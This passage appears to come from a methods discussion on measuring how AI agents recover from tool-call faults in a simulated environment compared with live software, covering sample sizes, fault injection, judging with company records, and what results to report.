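Waiting for natural faults would take a long time. If 2% of calls fail and one type of fault makes up a fifth of those failures, collecting 100 faults of that type takes about 25,000 calls, or 500 tasks of 50 calls, for each agent. A recovery rate of 80% measured on those 100 faults would still have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Collecting 100 faults of a type that makes up 1% of failures would take 10,000 tasks, so researchers would have to inject rare faults into the live run as well.

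The researchers should use the company's own records to judge whether a recovery succeeded. Language models are less reliable judges. Patel and colleagues cite a benchmark on which agreement involving a model judge was 0.61 on a standard scale, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 between human experts. The researchers should check the records again the next day to catch delayed damage.

For each type of fault, the study should then report the gap between sandbox and live recovery, the MMRV, and how much recovery the company would have lost by choosing the agent with the best sandbox score. A correlation alone is not enough, especially with few agents. Viola recommends publishing the full simulated and real results, with the number of trials for each figure, and stating which decision the benchmark is meant to support. Under Viola's method, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the loss on new tasks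 will be less than five points requires testing at least 120 randomly chosen tasks, even if the simulator makes no mistakes on those tasks.

With modest extra work, the same study could also measure whether recovery skills transfer. The researchers would test each agent on the live software before and after it trained in the simulated app, and compare the results.
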